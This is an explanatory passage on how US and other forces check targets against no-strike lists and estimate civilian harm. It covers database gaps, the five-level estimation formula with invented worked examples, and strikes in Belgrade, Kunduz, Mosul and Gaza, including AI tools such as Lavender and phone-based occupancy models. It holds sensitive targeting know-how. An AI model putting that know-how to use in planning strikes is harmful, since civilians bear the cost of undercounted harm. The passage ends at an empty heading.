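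Sometimes an analyst notices a change but the official record is not updated. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the school site in Minab in a tool that was also not linked to the official database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to fill the posts. The loss of experienced staff makes outdated data a bigger problem.

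Since 2018 the Defense Intelligence Agency has been working on a replacement for the MIDB, called the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). It is meant to take in data automatically, include public sources, and follow military units as they move. The first of five planned modules, for infrastructure, came out in May 2020. GAO's formal recommendation that year addressed the agency's lack of a comprehensive plan for consulting the commands and agencies that would use MARS, some of which could not tell what became of their suggestions. In the meantime, the MIDB was to get only limited software improvements.

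In October 2024 a DIA spokesperson told Defense One that MARS would be fully operational in 2026, about a year later than planned. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* reported that the programme's manager, Katherine Bukolt, was still aiming for early 2026. She told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, that analysts would then be able to do all their work in MARS and the agency could retire the MIDB. But at the end of June 2026 the MIDB was in the news for its part in the Minab strike, including in T24's Turkish report *Pentagon’un eski veri tabanı facia getirdi* (2026). According to The Decoder, the transition is years behind schedule.

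MARS should make it easier to notice that a site has changed. But moving a record into MARS does not check it, so a clinic entered under a depot's code will still be missing from a search for clinics. Defense officials also told GAO that a number of the tools meant to connect to MARS would need significant and possibly costly modernisation first.

### What the comparison can find

Software can compare proposed targets with no-strike entries by identification number, function code, name, position and shape, and it can repeat the comparison each time a list changes. It can check a thousand targets as easily as one, and it does not skip entries as a tired person might. For a force that strikes hundreds of sites a day, this is an improvement on manual checking. How many conflicts the software finds depends on what the entries contain.

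The Joint Chiefs of Staff require each entry on a no-strike list to include at least the country, identification number, record status, function code, name, one coordinate and the method used to obtain it. The entry doesn't have to include an outline of the site. The underlying record should have corner points, but in 2009 the Joint Chiefs wrote only that analysts would "ideally" draw an accurate outline and store it in a different database. Some older entries therefore probably still consist of a single point.

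A no-strike list might record a hospital as a single point at the centre of its grounds, which measure 300 metres by 200. The software warns the operator when a target lies within 50 metres of a protected point. If someone nominates the hospital laundry as a weapons store, no warning appears, because the laundry is 120 metres from the centre, though well inside the fence. Widening the warning distance to 200 metres would catch the laundry, but it would also flag buildings up to 100 metres beyond the fence on the long sides. In a dense city, nearly every target would set off several warnings, and operators would get used to dismissing them. If the list records the hospital's outline instead, the software can test whether the laundry is inside it, and can extend the outline by the weapon's reach to see what else is in danger.

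A recorded position can also be wrong by more than any warning distance would cover. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest writing coordinates in degrees, minutes and seconds, but a phone usually gives decimal degrees. If an aid worker reports a latitude of 31.45 degrees and a clerk enters it as 31 degrees 45 minutes, the clinic's recorded position moves about 33 kilometres north. The entry looks normal, and the verifiers' search for coordinates at city centres would not find it.

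A protected building inside a military compound can be mislabelled even when the outlines are accurate. If a clinic stands on a naval base, the outline of the base covers it, and the clinic takes on the base's military label unless it has its own record. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a separate record. They put the base on the target list and the clinic on the no-strike list, and tell staff to assume that the clinic is a clinic unless intelligence confirms otherwise. The two entries may share an identification number and differ only in function code, number suffix and usually name, so a program that compares numbers and ignores suffixes could treat the base and clinic as one site. Perhaps more often, nobody has outlined the clinic at all. The New York Times reported that the site of the school in Minab had once been part of the neighbouring base, and Albergotti leaves open the possibility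 that analysts knew of the school but failed to add it to the database.

An empty result means only that there is no matching record, not that there is no school. The operator sees the same thing on the screen whether an analyst searched the street last month and found only warehouses, nobody has ever searched it, or somebody found a school and recorded it in another system. A date for the last search of the area would help separate these cases, but the minimum fields of 2015 do not include one. Without it, an operator can easily mistake "no conflict found" for evidence that no school is there.

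### What happens when a target matches an entry

If the protected place is near the target or inside its boundary, the attack may still go ahead. Staff treat the place as a "collateral object", try to reduce the damage to it, and include it in the estimate of civilian harm. The commander then weighs that harm against the military advantage.

If the target is itself on the no-strike list, staff may not attack it until it has lost its protection. Intelligence must show that the enemy is using it for military purposes. The regional commander or a designated representative must then approve the change, unless higher authority has named someone else, and the command must record the time and the reason. Analysts add a second database record with a "hostile" code and keep the protected one. Staff move the site from the no-strike list to the target list. In addition, under the First Geneva Convention,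 a hospital loses its protection only after its occupants ignore a warning, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. Troops under fire from a protected place do not have to change the lists first, and neither does a force that has confirmed a military use and must act quickly.

Getting a place back on the list is much less orderly. If a protected place that has become a target shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, commands should work with the analysis centres to remove the protected record and leave only the military one. If troops occupy a school in January 2024 and leave in the spring of 2025, its protected record may be gone by the time the pupils return that September. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the analysis centre to keep the removed entry under review, and they recommend periodic checks of the military one, but Enclosure C has no procedure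 for a military site that becomes civilian. Somebody has to notice the pupils and nominate the school as if it were new, and a force at war has much less reason to notice the enemy leaving a school than moving into one.

### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the target, which it misidentified as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to a U.S. House committee that July.

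An officer had the agency's street address but no map that showed the building. The officer estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets, a method for navigating on foot that is unsuitable for aiming bombs, and picked the wrong building, about 300 metres from the agency. Reviewers then checked the site for protected places, but the military and intelligence databases still had the Chinese embassy at its old address in the old town. China had moved the embassy across the river to New Belgrade in 1996, and American diplomats had visited the new building.

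Every database returned the same result because all of them had the same gap. Repeating the comparison, running it faster, or using a modern program with the same records would not have changed that result. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement agency and telephoned colleagues about it, but this did not lead anyone to stop the mission. The officer's information was useful because it came from outside the databases.

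### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list with correct coordinates. MSF had sent those coordinates to the American and Afghan authorities again four days earlier, after the Taliban captured the city.

The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had taken over. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described that November how the crew missed it. The aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early for a different task, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data. Its electronic link failed in flight, so headquarters could not send anything to the crew. The aircraft then moved away from the city because of a missile threat, and when the crew entered the correct coordinates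 from there, the sensors pointed to an empty field. The crew looked for a building that matched the description they had heard by radio and chose the hospital.

About a minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The attack lasted 29 minutes according to the military and at least an hour according to MSF, whose staff were telephoning American officers during it.

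Automatic comparison would have been useful at Bagram. A computer can compare a pair of coordinates with a list in well under a second, and a program that checked every position a crew reported could have raised an alarm before the first shot, provided that somebody was watching for it. Better records would have made no difference, because the records were right. Automatic comparison can't be relied on when the records are wrong, as they were in Belgrade.

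### Coordinates from aid groups

MSF's message to the authorities in Kunduz was an example of humanitarian notification, in which an organisation gives a fighting force the positions of its hospitals, warehouses and offices, and sometimes the routes and times of its convoys, and asks the force to avoid them. In many wars the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, collects this information and forwards it. Hospitals are legally protected whether or not they take part, but after notification the attacker can no longer claim not to have known about them, and the entry comes from people who know what is in the building. Notification is almost the only regular source for a no-strike list that does not depend on intelligence analysts noticing a site.

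The information must still be entered into the military's own system. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's procedure, an organisation without access to the MIDB sends the details to a coordinator, who enters them. The Joint Chiefs also warn that without active contact between the command and its sources, the information may be incomplete or hard to verify. Each step from an email to a database record to a unit's map takes time and can introduce a mistake like the misread latitude. The sender usually cannot see the entry, so people who know the clinic usually have no chance to notice that it is in the wrong place.

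On 1 April 2024 in Gaza, Israeli drones hit three World Central Kitchen cars one after another, killing seven aid workers, although the charity had coordinated the journey with the Israeli military. By the army's account, officers had not read a message saying that the workers would leave the warehouse in cars rather than in the aid lorries, and they thought the cars were carrying militants. Human Rights Watch counted eight Israeli strikes between October 2023 and May 2024 on aid convoys and premises whose positions aid organisations had given to the Israeli authorities. Convoys are hard to protect with a list of fixed points because a notification about one is out of date within hours and has to reach a drone crew about as fast as the cars travel.

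Notification also gives accurate locations to a force that wants to hit hospitals. In Syria, OCHA passed the positions of hospitals and other sites to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition. In December 2019 The New York Times compared 182 of these sites with records of air attacks and found that Russian or Syrian forces had damaged 27 of them since April, all hospitals or clinics. Some Syrian doctors came to believe that the attackers were using the coordinates to choose targets, and some organisations stopped sharing theirs. Russia left the arrangement in June 2020. Notification can inform a force that doesn't know where a hospital is, as it could have in Kunduz, but it doesn't protect the hospital from a force that knows and attacks anyway.

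## How collateral damage is estimated

In US practice, after staff check a nominated building against the no-strike list, a trained analyst estimates who else an attack on it would hurt, using a satellite image, a set of restricted tables and a short formula. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the procedure in CJCSI 3160.01, whose 2009 and 2015 versions differ in a few important ways.

Both versions rest on the same five questions, from whether anyone has identified the target to whether the expected harm is excessive. Analysts answer them by working through five levels. Level 1 covers identification and the surroundings. At levels 2, 3 and 4, the analyst looks for a way to strike without reaching civilians, and level 5 produces a casualty figure. Depending on that figure, the case may go to a higher commander. The commander has to judge whether the harm is excessive, because the tables do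 not determine that.

### The circle around the target

The basic tool is the collateral effects radius, the distance from an explosion beyond which the risk to civilians falls below a set limit. Analysts look up the radius for the weapon, fuze and estimation level, then draw it around the target to mark the collateral hazard area. If this area contains no home, school or other civilian object, the estimate is "low" and they can usually stop. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and they go on to the next level.

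At levels 1 to 3, the edge of the circle is where someone standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform would have a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. A person just outside it may still be in danger, so a "low" estimate does not mean that nobody will get hurt. The real risk there is probably well below 10 per cent, because the people who compile the tables round the values up and assume the least accurate guidance system for each guided warhead.

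The radius also has to allow for weapons that miss. Delivery error is the distance from the aimpoint within which 90 per cent of weapons land, and target location error is a similar measure for the coordinates. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the delivery error is 8 metres and the target location error is 6 metres, the total is √(8² + 6²) = 10 metres. This allows for slightly wrong coordinates of the right building, but not for exact coordinates of the wrong building, such as those used in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

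### Levels 1 to 4

Level 1 uses a single radius, large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. Before drawing it, the analyst confirms that someone has identified the target, outlines the target on an image, confirms that the rules of engagement allow an attack, and asks whether civilians also use the building. The analyst then searches the hazard area for civilian objects, including protected places that are on no list, and may ignore a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building with no roof. This search is probably the best chance of finding a school missing from the no-strike list, because someone has to look at the area itself as well as the records. The image will show the building but may not show how people use it.

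The analyst also looks for anything that could release poison or cause a flood, such as a refinery, a fertiliser plant or a dam. Specialist agencies model these hazards and add their own casualty figures if the force cannot keep the weapon's effects away from these sites. If the level 1 result is low, the force may use nearly any conventional weapon without restriction.

At level 2 the force limits itself to precision-guided weapons but does not yet choose one. The analyst can measure the radius from the outline of the whole target or from the exact point of aim. For a building 30 metres by 20 and a hypothetical radius of 50 metres, measuring from the outline extends the hazard area 50 metres beyond every wall. Measuring from an aimpoint in the centre extends it only 35 metres beyond the short walls and 40 beyond the long ones, so a house 45 metres from the building falls outside it. Using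 the aimpoint is reasonable as long as the bomb lands where the planners expect.

Level 3 assesses a particular warhead and fuze. A delay fuze lets a bomb penetrate the ground or the target before it explodes. The earth or walls then absorb the fragments, so the main danger to people outside is flying debris, and the hazard radius is usually smaller. If an outdoor civilian place such as a park or stadium is still in the hazard area, the case will end at level 5. If only buildings remain in the area, the analyst can try level 4.

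At Level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors and that any deaths would come from buildings collapsing. The radius ends where the blast would do less than 1 per cent structural damage to a neighbouring building. Analysts therefore need to know how the neighbouring buildings are constructed, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede takes a lot of time and intelligence. If they can't tell, they may use an average value for an "unknown" structure. With few exceptions, the bomb must have a delay fuze.

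Each higher level lets the analyst draw a smaller hazard area but places more restrictions on the crew. These can cover the choice of bomb, the fuze setting and sometimes the direction of approach, which matters because most fragments fly forward. In 2009, level 4 required a set approach direction for guided bombs, but by 2015 this was only a recommendation. Every restriction can make the strike more likely to fail or put the crew in more danger, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff explicitly present the levels as a trade-off between those risks and the risk to civilians.

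France uses the same five levels, and CICDE says its method is fully interoperable with the American and NATO versions. For levels 1 to 4, the French defence staff sets the permitted risk to civilians, for example at 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and analysts tighten the restrictions on munitions to keep that risk constant. Under French doctrine, each higher level automatically requires a more senior decision-maker. In the American system, a strike needs the highest approval mainly when the level 5 casualty estimate exceeds the threshold. CICDE also asks planners to estimate indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power after a strike on a power station, which the American casualty formula does not include.

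### Level 5: the casualty figure

Cases reach level 5 when no choice of weapon keeps civilians out of the hazard area. Some go there whatever the earlier levels produce, including targets that civilians also use and places where the enemy holds civilians as human shields. For each affected building the analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

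The affected floor area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors, multiplied by the share of the building inside the radius. The density comes from a regional table that lists types of building, with values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for a building if any part of it lies in the inner half of the radius. It is 0.25 for a building that only the outer half touches, because walls protect some of the people inside. "Casualties" here includes the injured.

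Suppose the target is a one-storey ammunition store of 6,000 square feet, and the planners have chosen a guided bomb with a delay fuze. Three civilian buildings lie at least partly within the radius. The numbers are invented.

| Building | Floor area (sq ft) | Share affected | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Factor | Casualties, day / night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1,500 | 100% | 2 / 4 | 1 | 3 / 6 |
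| Apartment block | 12,000 | 50% | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 / 6 |
| School | 12,000 | 25% | 20 / 0 | 0.25 | 15 / 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | | 20 / 12 |

If the casualty threshold for the operation is 15, the strike exceeds it by day but not at night. The analyst records the case as "5 Low" with the note "Night attack only". At level 5, "low" means at or below the threshold, so a night strike with twelve expected casualties is rated low.

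Because the factor has only two values, a small change in measurement can change the estimate sharply. If a more careful measurement put one corner of the apartment block inside the inner half of the radius, the block's factor would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the night total from 12 to 30. A difference of a metre or two on a satellite image could therefore determine whether the case goes to the Secretary of Defense.

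### People inside the target

The calculation above counts nobody inside the ammunition store because the formula covers the buildings around a target, and includes the target itself only if it is "dual-use", meaning that it serves both military and civilian purposes, such as a power station or media centre. As an exception, analysts also count human shields whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there, or whose status is unknown.

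Under the 2015 test, a facility is dual-use if it provides both military and civilian products or services, or if civilians staff or operate it. The 2009 version required that civilians "primarily" staff or operate it. If a facility meets the test, the analyst counts everyone in the building as a civilian, including any soldiers, unless intelligence supports a more specific breakdown. The casualty factor is always 1. This cautious rule favours civilians whenever the record shows that they are there.

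The two versions can give very different results for large buildings. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told analysts who had no better figure to count everybody they expected in the building, even if only a small part of it lay in the hazard area. By 2015 analysts were to count only the people in the part inside the radius for a bomb that explodes without a delay. If 1,000 people are spread evenly through a ministry and the radius covers 30 per cent of it, the estimate falls from 1,000 to 300. The newer rule is closer to what one bomb would do to a very large building, provided the rest of it stays standing.

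### One wrong label

Suppose that the army has left the ammunition store and a clinic has moved in, but the target record still describes a store. The analyst enters the same neighbours and gets the same totals, 20 people by day and 12 at night. Neither total includes the clinic's patients and staff, who number 90 by day and 30 at night at invented densities of 15 and 5 people per 1,000 square feet. If the record had described the building as dual-use, the same formula would have given 110 by day and 42 at night. If it had correctly described a clinic with no military use, the analyst would have had to stop before making an estimate, because nobody could have confirmed a lawful target.

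The worksheet has no line for the occupants of a purely military building, so the analyst cannot correct the omission by working more carefully. Better measurements of the neighbouring walls improve only the figures for the house, the apartments and the school.

A wrong label on a neighbouring building has a different effect. If the target really is an ammunition store but the database lists the school as a barracks, the analyst leaves the school out of the estimate, because barracks are not civilian objects. The day total falls from 19.5 to 4.5, which rounds up to 5, while the night total stays at 12. Both are now below the threshold, so the "Night attack only" restriction no longer applies. A planner trying to minimise civilian harm would then choose to attack by day, when the school is full.

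The 2009 and 2015 versions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's collateral damage estimation methodology both note that, according to operational feedback, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The note was in the main text in 2009 and in a footnote by 2015. Under the 2015 version, the estimating analyst only has to confirm that somebody else has identified the target. The five levels therefore estimate in great detail the harm around a target that is assumed to be correctly identified. A commander who sees "5 Low" beside a target may also wrongly take it as a sign that the target's identity has been checked.

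### How old the pictures may be

The 2009 text required commands to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested change. The 2015 text says only that they "should" keep to these limits. It is stricter in one respect, because the 180-day limit no longer applies automatically and the force's commander or a formal representative must approve it. An analyst with no image from the last 90 days must also explain the added risk to the commander.

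The condition for the longer limit became narrower between 2009 and 2015. The 2009 wording covered any change in the area, while the 2015 wording covers only changes in "collateral objects", meaning the civilian places around the target. It therefore does not cover a change in the target itself, such as a store that has become a clinic. Both versions also rely on the absence of signs of change, which means little if, for example, no drone has filmed the street since the spring.

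### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the method a mixture of "probability, statistical analysis, and operational art" and tell analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count. The 2015 text lists what the method excludes.

The method does not apply to nuclear weapons or to cyber and other information operations. Estimates are not required for direct fire from tanks and machine guns, or from aircraft guns and rockets up to 105 mm, because the danger comes from the scatter of the rounds rather than the reach of each blast. In 2009 the exclusion covered only aircraft weapons below 105 mm. The wider wording includes the largest gun on the AC-130, the type of aircraft that fired on the hospital in Kunduz. The method also excludes the marking rounds that artillery observers use to correct their aim, and it does not cover cluster munitions or rocket-assisted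 shells beyond level 3.

The estimate does not account for weapon malfunctions, unforeseen delivery errors, or a crew that changes its approach. It also excludes people passing by, such as drivers and pedestrians, unless their presence is predictable with reasonable certainty. The tables assume rolling country with soft soil, and on flat open ground the dangerous distance can be much larger than the printed value. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that nobody has worked out the effects of debris thrown by blast, although they know from operations that it is a significant danger. They bar the method from live-fire training because it allows more risk than they permit there.

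The 2015 list also includes secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off a weapons store, which the 2009 list did not mention. The method excludes them because nobody can predict them consistently. The target in the worked example was an ammunition store, but the estimate of 20 daytime casualties does not include any caused by the ammunition exploding.

Troops who find a target at short notice often make a "field" estimate instead. A pilot or forward observer usually makes it and reports the result by radio, normally without a level 4 analysis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that creates more risk, and want at least one certified analyst among the people who approve the strike.

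### Mosul, 17 March 2017

Two Islamic State snipers in a large two-storey building fired on Iraqi special forces in Mosul's al-Jadida district. The forces' air controller asked for a strike, a coalition officer in Erbil approved it, and an American aircraft dropped one guided bomb, a GBU-38. The bomb carried 192 pounds of explosive, according to Air Force Times' *ISIS largely to blame for deadly March 17 airstrike in Mosul* (2017). The strike was one of about 80 in the city that day.

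The building collapsed. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017), by CJTF-OIR, the American-led task force against Islamic State, reports that 101 civilians died on the lower floors and four next door, with 36 more unaccounted for. Other counts are higher. Iraqi civil defence first reported 278 dead and then 142, according to Task & Purpose's *DoD Investigation Into Deadly Mosul Airstrike Says US Bomb Ignited ISIS Explosives*. A case record posted by Airwars (2022), a group that tracks civilian deaths, gives a range of 230 to 520.

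CENTCOM, the US regional command, concluded in its *Executive Summary of Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* (2017) that the strike had complied with the law and the rules of engagement. Investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had put in the building. CENTCOM reported residues that did not match the bomb, and damage that was greater than the bomb could have caused and in a different place. Pulse Nigeria's *US probe finds more than 100 civilians killed in Mosul air strike* quotes CENTCOM's analysis that the bomb alone should have damaged at most 16 to 20 per cent of the building, at the front of the second floor.

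On that account, the strike fell under an exclusion that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had written 15 months earlier. But the approval was flawed even apart from the explosives, because the officer who gave it did not know that people were inside. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who investigated the strike, wrote that the officer would otherwise have refused. The building's owner had invited the victims in after Islamic State fighters drove them out of their homes, according to NPR's *Pentagon Blames 105 Civilian Deaths From Mosul Strike On Secondary Explosion* (2017). Bad weather had kept the coalition from filming the building for two days. Defense Daily, which drew on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, reported that staff did not make even an informal estimate just before the strike. The snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 metres, and earlier observation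 had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there.

A formal estimate would have been accurate here only with the right headcount. If analysts had known that more than 100 people were sheltering in the building and had treated the building as dual-use, they would have counted everyone within the radius for a bomb without a delay fuze. That radius would almost certainly have covered the whole house, so the estimate would have been near 100, which is about right even though the formula does not account for hidden explosives. Using a standard density for a family home, they would probably have estimated only a handful.

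Whether the strike was lawful depends on what the coalition knew or should have known beforehand, as Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains, so the death toll alone does not settle it. Isler's finding rests on the information the approving officer had. John Emery, a scholar who has written on the ethics of collateral damage estimates, told Defense Daily that the United States had been negligent and had assumed away a high probability of civilian deaths. The released documents don't resolve this disagreement, because the reports that reached CENTCOM before the strike conflicted on how high the risk was.

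### Comparing estimates with outcomes

One case cannot show how accurate the method is in general, and by early 2021 nobody had measured its accuracy. A 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis concluded that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". It recommended comparing estimates with the results of strikes, as a Joint Staff study had urged in 2010. Lewis thought the comparison might show that analysts overestimate harm in some situations and underestimate it in others. Overestimates lead commanders to give up strikes they could have carried out, while underestimates lead to the deaths of civilians nobody expected to be in danger.

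The radii have a decent basis because they come from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. Information about how many people are in each building, and whether it is the kind of building the record describes, is probably less reliable. Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on structures have a systematic problem, with civilians dying whom nobody anticipated when approving the strike. If so, the worst errors may well be among strikes with an estimate of zero, and a study of only the cases that reached level 5 would miss them.

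Lewis said the military had not done the comparison because no one in the Pentagon was responsible for promoting such work and it had no dedicated funding. A comparison also needs a reliable count of the dead, but the disputed toll in Mosul suggests that after a building collapses in a war zone, there may be several counts that differ by hundreds.

### What software does and what AI could change

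Software already does much of the arithmetic. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised two programs for this, and according to a 2019 Air Force document, the services had made a later program, DCiDE, mandatory. Such programs can look up a radius, draw the hazard area, mark the no-strike entries inside it and add up the estimated casualties. CENTCOM told Defense Daily that the method is not itself an algorithm and that trained analysts have to provide the inputs. When asked how well DCiDE works, Lewis said there was no real answer.

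Image recognition could supply some of those inputs. A model could outline every building in the hazard area, count floors, estimate the type of construction for level 4, and compare this week's image with last month's. That would help with analysts' slowest work and make it practical to repeat an estimate just before a strike instead of relying on one from weeks earlier. Other software counts the people present, for example from phone data. But image recognition would still have trouble telling a school from an office. If a model labels a school as an office, the formula uses the wrong population density, and the total doesn't show that the label was uncertain.

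Software can also search for a strike plan that stays under the threshold. Maven already suggests munitions for a target, and a program could easily try 200 combinations of bomb, fuze, aimpoint and hour, more than any analyst has time for. Used well, this could spare many people. But picking the lowest of many uncertain estimates favours the ones that are too low. Suppose the true figure is 18 for all 200 combinations, and the estimates scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest estimate will be about 10. With a threshold of 15, the program would report a plan that passes, although none does. A second estimate of the chosen plan, made by a different analyst from different pictures, would catch most of this error.

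None of this affects the label on the target. A language model that searched for signs that a target's use had changed would address what the Joint Chiefs of Staff name as the cause of most incidents. Under the 2015 division of work, however, the people who identify targets would be responsible for the result, and the analyst making the estimate would only have to confirm that they had finished.

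## Estimating how many civilians are present and how many deaths are accepted

Many decisions to strike depend on comparing the number of civilians the staff expect to harm with a casualty threshold, above which an officer has to ask someone more senior. The expected number depends mostly on how many people the staff think are in the building, and that forecast can be wrong. The threshold is a policy that can be set too high or too low, but a better threshold does not correct a bad forecast. The officer who approved a 2017 strike in Mosul did not know that people were in the house, so the strike would have passed even a threshold of zero.

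### Counting the people in a building

The most reliable way to count the people in a building is to watch or listen to it shortly before the strike. A New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), drew on interviews with more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials to describe the most thorough methods used in Gaza. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, and could learn how many floors the target had climbed. Sometimes they also tried to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour.

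Using records takes much less work. Staff can look up who lived at an address, or multiply floor area by a standard density, as US analysts do with their population tables. But records describe peacetime and are often many years old. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that the team used census figures that were probably very old. Human Rights Watch (2024) found population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza in the source code of an Israeli military website, apparently published by mistake. The figures were consistent with a census from ten years earlier.

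After an evacuation, the old records are far too high, and phone data offers a quick correction. According to Kingsley, the Israeli military split Gaza into 620 sectors, typically covering a few city blocks, and used the signals reaching cell towers to work out how many phones were still active in each. Staff compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. They then assumed that the people in any one building had left at the same rate as their neighbours:

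expected occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents who remain

If half of a neighbourhood's residents seemed to have left, a house with ten registered residents was counted as holding five. Abraham's report on Lavender described the same method eight months before the Times did. Abraham's sources said that the method sometimes produced fractions of a person, and that nobody watched the house to check the result, to save time.

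The same kind of data can show crowding. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes a map in a Beersheba control room with green zones that up to 75 per cent of residents had left, and blue zones in the south that held up to three times their normal population. But the officers who spoke to Abraham described only scaling the figures down. A later report in the NZ Herald says software also counted people in drone footage, which helps when people are in a street or a camp but not when they are under a roof.

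### A correct average and a crowded house

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sector had 100 houses with ten residents each before the war. Phone activity falls to a fifth of normal, so staff correctly estimate that 200 people remain and count two people per house.

| Houses | People actually in each | Estimate for each | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 150 |
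| 1, sheltering displaced families | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| All 100 | | | 200 |

The estimate for the sector as a whole is exactly right, but the estimate for the crowded house is 48 people too low, so a strike there would be allowed under a threshold of 20 civilian deaths, or even five.

Only one house in a hundred is crowded, but a force that attacks people at home is more likely to strike it than that proportion suggests, because empty houses contain no targets and a house with more people is more likely to hold someone on a list. If the target is equally likely to be any of the 200 people, there is a one in four chance that the target is in the crowded house. On average, the target's house then holds 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 3, or about 15 people, against an estimate of two. Militants may not shelter as other people do, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

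On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military told Kingsley that it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen members of the family had lived in the house before the war, and by the time of the strike most people had left the surrounding neighbourhood. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents had remained, the formula would have given about three people in the house. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died.

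Phone reception had failed across Gaza several hours before that strike, so even an officer who traced each former resident's phone might have found nobody. A phone with a flat battery or no network looks the same as a phone whose owner has left. Power cuts therefore lower the estimate of civilians present, which puts them at greater risk, and are most likely where the bombing is heaviest. Tower signals can also place a phone in the wrong neighbourhood.

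The estimate also goes out of date. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In one case in mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was and who was with him. The money changer had already left, and the strike killed two women.

From November 2023, senior officers of the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model produced badly wrong estimates, according to two US officials. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. Internal assessments seen by the Times recorded little or no response for at least several weeks.

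### What the Israeli military accepted in Gaza

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, the Israeli command gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, now including strikes on rank-and-file fighters. Israeli rules have four levels of risk, with limits of zero, five, ten and 20 civilians, and in earlier wars officers rarely used the top two. Strikes near sensitive sites, such as schools or clinics, still needed approval from a senior commander, and Kingsley reports that it was regularly given.

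| Period | Target | Civilians an officer could risk without special permission | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Mostly commanders, depots and launchers | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | Any fighter or military site | 20 | Kingsley |
| First weeks of the war | Junior militants | 15 or 20, and for a time 5 | Abraham |
| From 5 November 2023 | Low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat | 10 | Kingsley |
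| From late January 2024 | Nearly all except the most senior | 10 | Kingsley |

The accounts do not match exactly. One of Abraham's sources said that officers hardly counted civilians in the first week, and that the limit then dropped from 15 to five before rising again. The source said the limit of five made strikes difficult when a whole family was at home. Different units may have worked to different limits, or the officers may have misremembered dates. The newspaper's dates are probably more reliable because it had military orders and checked them with officers who knew their content.

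The army accepted many more civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders. Abraham reports that it authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to reach Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander whose position it knew only roughly. An officer said the staff knew that a strike on a battalion commander that December would kill more than 100 civilians. Four officers told Kingsley that such strikes needed approval from senior generals or sometimes from political leaders.

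The lower thresholds affected more people because the army looked for its targets in their family homes. After Lavender marked someone, tracking software, including "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the person entered the home. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to strike there because homes were easy to link to names. For junior militants it used unguided bombs, to save the expensive ones, and chose houses of only a few floors, which a single bomb would bring down on everyone inside. The officers said analysts had often checked little more than that the target was a man, so the civilian harm estimate, which came from the phone formula, was almost the only remaining check that could stop a strike.

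The Israeli military told Abraham that it assesses each target for military advantage and expected harm, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It told the Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October, that the conflict was hardly comparable to others, and that its forces had consistently followed the law. It did not address questions about the occupancy model. A senior officer explained the October order by saying the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat.

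### Testimony from 2025 and 2026

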